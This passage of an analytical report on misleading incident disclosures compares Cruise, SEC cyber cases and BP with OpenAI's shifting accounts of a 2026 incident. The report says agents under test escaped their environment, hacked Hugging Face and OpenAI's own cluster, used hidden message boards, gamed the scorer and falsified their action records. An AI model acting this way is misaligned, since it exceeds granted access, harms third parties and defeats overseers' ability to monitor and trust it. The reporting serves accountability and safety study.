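Methods for spotting non-answers transfer better, provided that someone supplies the questions. A reader can write them down before opening the disclosure, then mark each one as answered, partly answered or unanswered. Experience with EvasionBench suggests that three levels are enough, and that two people should label the text separately and then discuss their differences. A language model can do a first pass, but a person should check any detailed reply it marks as direct, since it may have mistaken detail for an answer.

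These labels measure only whether a company supplied the information, so they can make an honest company look worse than a misleading one. Suppose a customer asks Ferrow on 4 March how many clinics lost records, and Ferrow replies that it does not yet know. CLARITY's scheme labels this answer a clear non-reply. If Ferrow falsely replies "One" on 10 March, the scheme labels that answer explicit.

Irregular's statements in August 2026 show the same limitation. A good classifier would probably have flagged the spokesperson's reply to Martin, which left the question open. It would have been much less likely to flag the later phrase "all relevant customers", which contained no hedge, was not a reply to a question, and gave no sign that Google was missing.

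## How were half-true incident reports exposed in other industries?

The problem with Irregular's phrase "all relevant customers" came to light because Google came forward, and rereading the phrase would not have revealed it. Older cases from other industries let us check how typical that is. In each case below, officials or lawyers later obtained company records and published what the company had known when it made its statement.

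### Cruise and the "complete stop"

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what employees had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff, so they could often establish to the minute when someone learned a fact.

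At 12:16 a.m., before they knew about the dragging, press staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in a 77-member chat channel that the car appeared to have moved after the collision. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, the leaders kept the original public statement because they thought editing it would hurt the company's credibility. Press staff went on giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon and showing them a 21-second video that ended at the moment of impact.

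The line is closer to a half-truth, though Quinn Emanuel called it inaccurate. The September 2024 *Consent Order* between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes the car as "initially coming to a stop" before it moved again. The line left out the few seconds after the stop. The staff who drafted it believed it was the whole story. By breakfast time their leaders knew it was not, but the wording had not changed.

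Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with a half-truth from the city's fire department, which had announced that rescuers found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but had not mentioned the driver who hit her first. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, and one Cruise executive wrote that the company was "under siege". That explains why Cruise emphasized the other driver, but it could have corrected the record on who hit her first without leaving out that its vehicle had dragged her.

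### Did playing the video count as telling?

Cruise's main defence is that it showed regulators a 45-second video of the whole accident. Employees summed up their approach as "the video speaks for itself". On 3 October they planned to give each agency a short summary, play the video and wait for questions.

In notes from the meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The video kept freezing during the briefing. At one point the presenter paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

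Accounts differ on how much of the video California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Nearly all the Cruise employees who attended said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full version, but called the dispute "really beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

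A third meeting that day supports the defence. Cruise showed the video to the city's transport, police and fire officials without technical trouble. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials had the video replayed, as many as half a dozen times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. It also sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. Both actions make it unlikely that Cruise was determined to hide the dragging from every regulator.

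But viewers can miss what a video shows. A Cruise vice president who had watched it that morning with an adviser to the mayor told Quinn Emanuel that she saw the car move again but didn't notice that it was dragging anyone. Some of the DMV's officials had reportedly looked away in shock. Cruise's staff knew what to look for and could have explained it in one sentence. Quinn Emanuel also heard secondhand that an employee had come out of the DMV meeting saying "we dodged a bullet".

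The defence is weakest for the written reports. NHTSA asks on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so it is hard to argue that the dragging was optional. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to several people, including two company lawyers who knew the car had moved again. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Some employees later said they had thought the form covered only the collision. For the next report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates of any kind.

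Cruise's account became fuller over the following months.

| Date | Audience | Cruise's wording | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Reporters | The car came to "a complete stop" after the impact | Everything the car did next |
| 3 October | NHTSA | A written account of the collision | Everything after the first stop |
| About 10 October | NHTSA | "There are no updates" | The same |
| 19 October | Public Utilities Commission | The car tried to reach "a minimal risk condition (MRC) by pulling out of the lane" | That the woman was underneath |
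| 24 October | The public | "pulling the individual forward approximately 20 feet" | That regulators had complained about not being told |
| January 2024 | The public | The car "dragged the individual" | Nothing about the movement itself |

The 19 October wording is arguably the most misleading of these for a lay reader. Regulators use "minimal risk condition" to mean a safe, controlled stop, but Cruise used it for the manoeuvre that dragged her. Cruise attached the full video to that answer, so the commission could find the missing fact, but only by watching to the end. Cruise used the plainest wording, "dragged", in its post announcing the report's release.

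### How the dragging came out

The first public report came from *Forbes*. On 5 October, one of its reporters told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, understood that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. The reporter quoted Cruise's "complete stop" line and asked to see the video to find out which account was right. Cruise decided not to respond, and *Forbes* published Peskin's claim the next day. Cruise's line was at least specific enough for someone with other information to challenge.

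The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for footage from all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the impact until police told the remote operator to disable the car. Cruise first showed a longer video from six cameras, which left out the lower front views that showed the dragging best. The officials objected that this was not the video they had seen before, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of the omission and partly because of how the car had behaved.

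NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over its first two reports. The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. They treated the report as false even though NHTSA already had the video showing the missing fact when it received the report.

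That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence to date did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it had not interviewed any of the regulators. Its review was also broader, covering briefings to several agencies, while the charge concerned one written report. A company may accept such a deal for reasons other than agreeing with every word of it. Neither document settles what any particular employee intended.

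### Four companies and the SolarWinds intrusion

In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had compromised SolarWinds software that many companies and government agencies used. The SEC began looking into what the affected organisations had disclosed. In June 2021 it published answers to questions from organisations it had asked to supply information voluntarily (SEC, 2021).

In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies. The table compares what each company had told investors with what the SEC found the company knew. It draws on the SEC's announcement, *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, reposted by Dissent (2024), and on a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024).

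| Company | What it told investors | What it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyber-attacks were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two related intrusions, and attackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Attackers had read a "limited number" of its emails, and it had no current evidence that they had entered its "other internal systems" | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud file-sharing service | $1 million |
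| Check Point | Intrusions were a risk, described in generic terms | It had suffered one | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Attackers had accessed encrypted customer credentials and taken some of its source code | How many credentials, and what kind of code | $990,000 |

Unisys paid more partly because the SEC also found fault with its internal procedures for deciding what to disclose.

Avaya's wording is the closest to the Northgate half-truth. The company mentioned one kind of stolen material and left out another, so a reader would assume that the attackers had reached only emails. The phrase "other internal systems" strengthens that impression, although a lawyer could argue that a cloud file-sharing service is not an internal system. Avaya could recover and review only 44 of the 145 files, so it did not know everything the attackers had seen, but it could have disclosed both numbers.

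Unisys and Check Point left their warnings much as they had been before the attack. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* groups them separately from Avaya and Mimecast, which had disclosed an attack but omitted details. Appeals courts disagree about whether such an outdated warning is misleading.

No court tested these findings. The companies neither admitted nor denied them, and the SEC brought its charges under provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to mislead. Avaya said it was pleased to have resolved the matter and that the SEC had taken its voluntary cooperation into account, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

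Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025), they did not think the missing details about the attacks were material to investors, especially since the press had already reported some of the incidents. They accused the majority of "donning a Monday morning quarterback's jersey", an American expression for criticising a decision in hindsight.

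The objection is fair for investors, who can learn little from the number of stolen files without knowing what was in them. It is less persuasive for a customer who had shared documents with Avaya and was trying to work out whether attackers had read them. The commissioners were applying securities law, which protects investors rather than customers.

The SEC did worse when a company fought back. In October 2023 it had sued SolarWinds itself and the firm's head of security. In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds first reported the attack, which the judge thought relied on hindsight. The surviving claims were mainly about a description of the company's security practices, posted on its website long before the attack. In November 2025 the SEC dropped those too, and it cannot bring them again. The four settlements still stand, but they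 are weak evidence of what a court would have decided, because they came three months after a judge had rejected similar criticism of SolarWinds's own incident report.

### BP and 5,000 barrels a day

In the SolarWinds cases, the facts that contradicted the disclosures were mostly in the companies' own files. BP's case is different because the missing fact concerned oil that cameras were filming as it poured into the sea.

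After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people, BP told investors in three filings that its damaged well was leaking an estimated 5,000 barrels of oil a day at most. Government scientists had published that figure. But in a complaint that BP settled in November 2012, the SEC alleged that the company already had internal data pointing to possible rates as high as 146,000 barrels a day. BP's executives kept defending the lower figure in public and dismissed higher estimates from outsiders.

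The 146,000 figure was an upper limit and proved much too high, so BP would also have misled people by publishing it alone. An honest filing could have given the official estimate and added that BP's own calculations covered a wide range, most of it far above that estimate. BP had a financial reason to prefer the low number, because US law sets the maximum fine for an oil spill partly by the barrel.

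Outsiders exposed the error by measuring the leak. In May, under pressure from Congress, BP released underwater video of the oil escaping. Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, tracked how fast features in the plume moved from frame to frame and estimated a flow of about 70,000 barrels a day. A government team later used several methods, including pressure readings taken when BP capped the well in July, and concluded that the flow had started at about 62,000 barrels a day and fallen to about 53,000.

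Those measurements were also disputed. In 2015 a federal judge found that the well had released 4 million barrels over 87 days, or about 46,000 a day. BP had argued for about 3.26 million, but even that averages roughly 37,000 a day, more than seven times the figure in its filings.

Investigators needed BP's internal estimates to show what it had known in the spring, because the measurements could not. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress, and admitted that it had withheld estimates far above 5,000 barrels a day from a committee that asked about the flow. It paid the SEC $525 million, and $4 billion to settle all the criminal charges, most of which concerned the deaths. But when the executive who had answered Congress went on trial in 2015, the judge dismissed the obstruction charge and a jury then acquitted him of lying to federal agents.

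### What exposed them

In each case, critics had to establish what had happened and what the company knew when it described the incident, and they used different evidence for the two.

| Case | What showed the missing fact | What showed that the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Video that city officials and NHTSA had also seen; a politician's account to *Forbes* | Time-stamped chat messages and meeting notes, which Cruise gave its lawyers |
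| The four SolarWinds customers | The companies' own records of the intrusions | The same records, examined during an SEC investigation |
| BP | Underwater video and pressure readings | Internal estimates, obtained by investigators |

The wording of the reports helped only a little in exposing them. The "complete stop" line gave the *Forbes* reporter something to ask Cruise about, and a careful investor might have wondered about "other internal systems". But a reader could not have learned about the 20 feet of dragging or the 145 files from either phrase.

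The most useful outside question was the DMV's video request of 10 October, which specified the cameras and the start and end points. By then Cruise had used or prepared versions lasting 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds, and only the 45-second version showed the dragging. Anyone shown part of a record can ask where the full record begins and ends, but the DMV also had the power to suspend a permit. A journalist who asked to see the video got no answer.

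Even with full access, Quinn Emanuel could not establish who had looked at the photographs showing how far the car had travelled. The photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened the database that day.

AI incidents are harder for outsiders to check than a street crash or a leaking well, because the developer may hold both kinds of evidence unless its model has entered another organisation's computers. In aviation, government investigators take charge of the flight recorders, so they do not depend on the airline's account.

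### The cases nobody found

These cases cannot show how companies' half-truths are usually exposed, because they include only those that were. Suppose companies publish 100 half-truths, and outsiders hold records that contradict 20 of them. If half of those 20 are exposed, but only 2 of the other 80 are, the public learns of 12. Outsiders' records will have exposed 10 of the 12, so a researcher might conclude that such records are a dependable safeguard, even though 88 of the 100 half-truths were never exposed.

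Choosing cases from official documents adds another bias, because regulators write up what they have the power to pursue. If a journalist notices an odd phrase and the company quietly corrects it, no consent order records the correction. Careful reading may therefore catch more half-truths than these cases suggest, though probably smaller ones.

Cruise's crash reports offer a rare example of omissions that had gone unnoticed. The October accident prompted Cruise to review all its earlier reports to NHTSA, and it found four more that needed further details about the crash and its automated driving system. NHTSA had already received all four, but Cruise amended them only after this review. They concerned low-speed crashes with no severe injuries, far less serious than the October accident.

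## How did OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in compare with the later ones?

OpenAI later published much of what was missing from its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, so readers can compare its early statements with its later ones. With Cruise, investigators had to obtain internal records to show what the company had left out. OpenAI published a post on 21 July 2026, updated it twice, gave a conference talk on 5 August, and released a technical report with a shorter summary on 26 August. Hugging Face, journalists and two outside research groups supplied other parts of the story.

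### What happened, and when the public heard

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws. They were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Most of the dates before 16 July come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event or statement |
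|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, and they shut it down |
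| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are breaking into its own systems |
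| 20 July | OpenAI links those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds seven points to its post, naming Artifactory and reporting access to four accounts at other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI adds that it is working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research |
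| 5 August | At the Black Hat conference, OpenAI describes the agents' activity since May and the attack on its own systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report and summary, and METR and Redwood publish their findings |

The public learned what the agents had done weeks before it learned what OpenAI's staff had noticed. Willison's timeline, based on the Black Hat talk, shows agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, but shows nobody at OpenAI reacting until the July outage. The late-May observation and the 27 June alert became public three weeks later, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported them from the technical report.

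Even then, the June alert was easy to miss. OpenAI described it in one paragraph on page 8 of the technical report, but left it out of both the table of key events at the end and the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the summary, OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response had not been aware of the message board, but did not mention that on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

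### Two preliminary statements

OpenAI and Hugging Face both published before they had finished investigating, but they handled their uncertainty differently. In *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face said which facts it was unsure of. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and it did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents belonged to a developer testing its own models, but Hugging Face had already told readers not to rely on either guess.

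OpenAI wrote on 21 July that it was sharing "preliminary findings". The label was accurate, but it covered the whole post, so readers could not tell which sentences might change. Several sounded settled, including one that began "All evidence suggests".

Hugging Face also had to correct its later timeline. According to Dubach, it clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own systems. On 30 July it added that the people who maintain ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test. It also withdrew its firmer wording about stolen answer keys, writing instead that the names and files of some datasets suggested a connection to the test. Dubach considers dated corrections like these a sign of good reporting, but they don't reach everyone. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us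 7 bullets*, described one correction as a "quiet" update. That update clarified that the agents had entered a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and had not hacked Modal itself.

### "Partner to address"

OpenAI (2026) titled its 21 July post *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The two companies were working together by then, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave the post a friendly quotation. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Delangue also wrote on X that the companies had worked closely together for 24 hours and that OpenAI had shown no malicious intent.

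But the title leaves out that one partner's models had attacked the other. "OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test" would have been shorter and more informative. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI's first contact, on 17 July, came from a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI accepted in the post's first paragraph that its models were responsible, and further down it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. The title would therefore mislead mainly people who read nothing else, which may be most people who see it on social media. OpenAI did not apologise in the post, although Hugging Face, the victim, had apologised to its own users for the disruption.

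### "Highly isolated"

OpenAI also wrote that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment", where models could use the network only to install software through one internal service. It didn't name the service, Artifactory, probably because its maker, JFrog, was still fixing the flaw the agents had used.

OpenAI disclosed further on that the agents had escaped through that service, so it was not hiding the failure. But a reader would naturally assume that this was the first such failure and that it resulted from a flaw nobody could have known about. According to the technical report, agents had already used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May and gained administrator access to it on 26 June. OpenAI's responders discovered that takeover on 5 July, and the company reported the flaw behind it to JFrog the next day. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on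 the internet early on 8 July.

This is the clearest half-truth in the post. OpenAI chose to describe only one opening in the environment, and the missing fact is about that opening, so the omission would probably meet even the "close fit" that the Sixth Circuit required in the Loyalty Ventures case. The missing fact also changes how much blame readers would assign, because in Coombs's terms an escape through an unknown flaw is an accident, while one through a service that agents had taken over less than two weeks earlier looks preventable.

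OpenAI has a reasonable reply. After the outage, its staff removed the shared credentials from new tests, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the service, so they may have believed the environment was secure again. The agents then used a different flaw, which really was unknown. "Highly isolated" can also describe an environment's design, whether or not it worked. But readers couldn't weigh that reply without knowing about the repairs, which OpenAI could have disclosed in one sentence: "Agents compromised this service in late June, and we rebuilt it before restarting the tests."

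### "Discovered this anomalous activity internally"

After describing how a model had found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The word "this" seems to refer to the break-in, which would make the claim wrong, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in, stopped it and announced it. OpenAI's alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, was about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI later wrote that this activity had not been part of the chain of events leading to Hugging Face.

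OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in almost by chance. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of an intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. OpenAI's security team had found something internally, but needed Hugging Face's help to understand it.

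The sentence is true if "anomalous activity" means only what the agents did inside OpenAI. OpenAI's next paragraph supports that reading, because there OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But most readers would conclude that OpenAI had noticed its escaped agents without help and fairly quickly. Dates would have corrected that impression, but OpenAI gave none for the escape, the alert or the moment it made the link.

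Journalists supplied the dates. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, and that OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Reuters also dated the attempted escape to about 9 July and the start of the intrusion to 11 July, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion.

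An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's technical report later supported the story's main points. In July, agents first reached the internet on the 8th, the intrusion began on the 11th, and OpenAI connected the two on the 20th. Some smaller detail may have been wrong, but the spokesperson's reply was evasive because it cast doubt on the whole story without giving readers anything they could check.

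### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In its July post, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up their message board in July, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR and Redwood concluded that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer in order to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag, so they could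 have passed with the flags they already had.

The difference matters because an agent that tries to make stolen answers look honest is attempting to deceive as well as cheating. Arnold and Llerena wrote before these findings, so they had to leave open whether the models had tried to hide what they did, which bears on whether American laws required a report. METR and Redwood found that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people, so a lawyer could still argue over whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

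OpenAI's first explanation was probably an honest mistake. OpenAI had linked the break-in to its models only a day earlier, while METR and Redwood drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR and Redwood also relied heavily on AI tools to read this material, and warned that the tools were often unreliable. But OpenAI was too confident in its July post. It could accurately have written, "So far, the models appear to have been looking for test solutions."

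OpenAI did not fully adopt the new explanation in August. In the technical report, it still described the models as trying to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face. In the summary, it called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but added that many agents had kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right flag because they were worried about the scorer. Both accounts could be partly right, since some agents may have wanted answers and others may have wanted information about the scorer. But anyone who read only the technical report would get July's explanation.

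### The 28 July reassurance

A week after its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "not identified any other activity" as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion, which it described as a "platform-level compromise". By then the company had spent more than a week dealing with a serious compromise of its own research systems.

| | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's research systems, 19 July |
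|---|---|---|
| Control the agents gained | Full control of at least one production machine, and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines | Full control of a machine, then administrator access to a cluster |
| Credentials they obtained | Credentials for cloud, database, messaging and other services | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool |
| Other people's data | Five customer datasets | None belonging to customers, according to OpenAI |
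| What the company did next | Rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials | Removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and began rebuilding the cluster |

OpenAI's responders removed those 22 accounts in the first hours of 20 July, according to the technical report. OpenAI has not said when it counted the 956 secrets, so its staff may not have had that number on 28 July. But by then they had started to rebuild the whole cluster, so they knew that agents had gained administrator access.

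The sentence is easier to defend if it referred only to other organisations. The update's next point was about accounts at outside services, and OpenAI contrasted the "account-level" access there with the platform-level compromise at Hugging Face. The day's news was also about outside victims. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal's chief technology officer had confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers' assets. Whoever wrote the update could easily have been thinking only about who else the agents had attacked.

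But OpenAI wrote "any other activity", without limiting it to outsiders. The following day, it listed actions "within our own network" among the things its advisers were checking, so it did consider its own systems relevant. It also can't easily argue that the 19 July compromise was part of the Hugging Face incident, and therefore not "other" activity, because it separated the two in the technical report. It could fairly argue that damage to its own research systems was less serious than damage to somebody else's. But readers were also trying to judge how far the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, and the two compromises look similar in that respect.

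The sentence was therefore a half-truth. Adding "at any outside organisation" would have made it accurate, but would also have prompted reporters to ask about OpenAI's own systems. Readers can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. OpenAI corrected the impression eight days later at Black Hat, and Axios put the earlier takeover of Artifactory in its headline, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

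Readers could easily infer too much from another sentence in the same update, where OpenAI wrote that "No models planned for upcoming release" had helped to exploit Hugging Face. Forlini took this to mean that none of the models was intended for public release. But one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already come out that month, so its release was no longer "upcoming". OpenAI did correct a misleading phrase from 21 July, when it had called the other model "pre-release", which suggested it would soon be a product. The update described that model as a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

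### "Should have" or "could have"?

OpenAI wrote in its August summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It used almost the same sentence in its technical report, also from August, but with "could have" instead of "should have".

OpenAI dated both documents 26 August, and Axios and Forlini each quoted "could" from the technical report that day, so the difference between the two texts is not evidence that OpenAI made an admission and later softened it. A company can edit a web page without announcing it, so anyone who wants to rely on a single word should save a dated copy.

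"Should" means that OpenAI fell short of what it ought to have done, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible. The stronger wording would be much more useful to a lawyer suing the company. OpenAI used it in the summary, which more people were likely to read, and also admitted there that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed to the incident. But the summary left out the 27 June alert and the figure of 956 secrets, which technical readers were given alongside the weaker "could".

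In both documents, OpenAI also wrote that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This makes the problem look like a missing tool, although an existing tool had raised an alert about an earlier run in June, two weeks before the breach, and staff had let that run continue. The alert gave no sign of danger to Hugging Face, so stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to examine the message board before launching the next tests.

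### What did OpenAI know on 21 July?

OpenAI listed only itself as the author of the July post, so outsiders can't tell who wrote it or which staff the writers consulted. Outsiders can still use the later documents to estimate who inside the company knew each fact missing from the post.

| Fact missing on 21 July | When OpenAI disclosed it | Probable state of knowledge on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was largely an effort to understand the scorer | 26 August, in part | Unknown to anyone |
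| A team saw disallowed internet access in late May | 26 August | Known to some staff, perhaps not the authors |
| Responders identified the message board on 27 June | 26 August | Known to some staff, perhaps not the authors |
| Agents took over Artifactory before the July tests | 5 August | Known to the leaders of the security response, and left out |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July | 5 August | Known to responders, and left out |
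| Agents had used an account at another outside service | 28 July | Known to the security team by 20 July, and left out |
| The vulnerable service was Artifactory | 28 July | Known, and left out with good reason |
| Which outside service stored the agents' files | Not disclosed by 26 August | Known, and still undisclosed |

The omission of the Artifactory takeover is the hardest to explain by ignorance. OpenAI had opened a formal security incident on 5 July, and whoever wrote about the security team's work two weeks later had presumably spoken to that team. It is easier to believe that the writers hadn't heard about the May observation, because even the leaders of the July response apparently hadn't.

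OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the other omissions. It might have wanted to warn the owner of the outside account before mentioning it publicly. It had also been investigating its own cluster for only a day or two, and an early description could have been wrong. But it could still have written that agents had also compromised some of its internal systems and that it was assessing the damage.

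More senior staff may also have had a general warning. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. This warning was much less specific than a report that agents had escaped, but if the story is accurate, some executives already knew that employees had questioned the monitoring when OpenAI wrote about its "highly isolated" tests.

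### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI published its first account one day after making the link, while its engineers were still rebuilding their systems. If it had waited until it could answer every question, other developers would have gone another month without knowing that their own test environments might be unsafe. Companies would also have less reason to publish early if critics treated every later addition as proof that they had hidden something.

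OpenAI kept its promise to publish more. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions by saying the investigation was still under way, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, as Fortune (2026) reported. The report appeared about a month later. OpenAI also placed its July updates above the original post and left the old text in place, so readers could see what had changed. But it did not correct "highly isolated" or "discovered this anomalous activity internally" in either update.

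The best evidence of good faith is that OpenAI disclosed the warnings it had missed. The late-May observation and the 27 June alert were embarrassing, and the evidence for them was inside the company. In Dye's model, a company hides facts like these when outsiders can't tell whether it has them. But by late August OpenAI had less hope of keeping them private. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. OpenAI may have chosen to disclose the warnings itself rather than wait for them to come out.

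### What was still missing in August?

Journalists usefully listed the unanswered questions. Soon after the first post, The Record noted that OpenAI had not said which data the agents had accessed, how long they had access, or which software was vulnerable. It also thought the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face, with OpenAI emphasising stolen credentials and Hugging Face a malicious dataset. The technical report later showed that both had played a part. On 29 July, Forlini was still waiting to learn exactly when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. By the end of August, the public had answers to all these questions.

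Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed further omissions on the day the reports appeared. OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. It also included no code, although Hugging Face did, and left out the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat.

That list also needs checking. The technical report quotes one of the agents' messages, from May, and OpenAI's summary, published the same day as the report, reproduces several more. METR and Redwood's agreed questions also covered the prompts, so their report is a better place to look for them than OpenAI's.

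Some gaps concern people's decisions more than the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has described what on-call staff advised on 27 June, but not why they thought the run could safely continue or whether they told anyone more senior. It also has not said who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew about the message board.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported a separate episode in which OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Researchers saw evidence that employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down, and OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose it. The episode did not necessarily belong in OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, but that report included other earlier activity for context, and nobody reading it in August could have known that this case was missing.

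## What makes an AI incident report credible to an outsider?

Outsiders who cannot see a company's logs can still check its incident report for features that are easy for an honest company to include but risky for one with something to hide.

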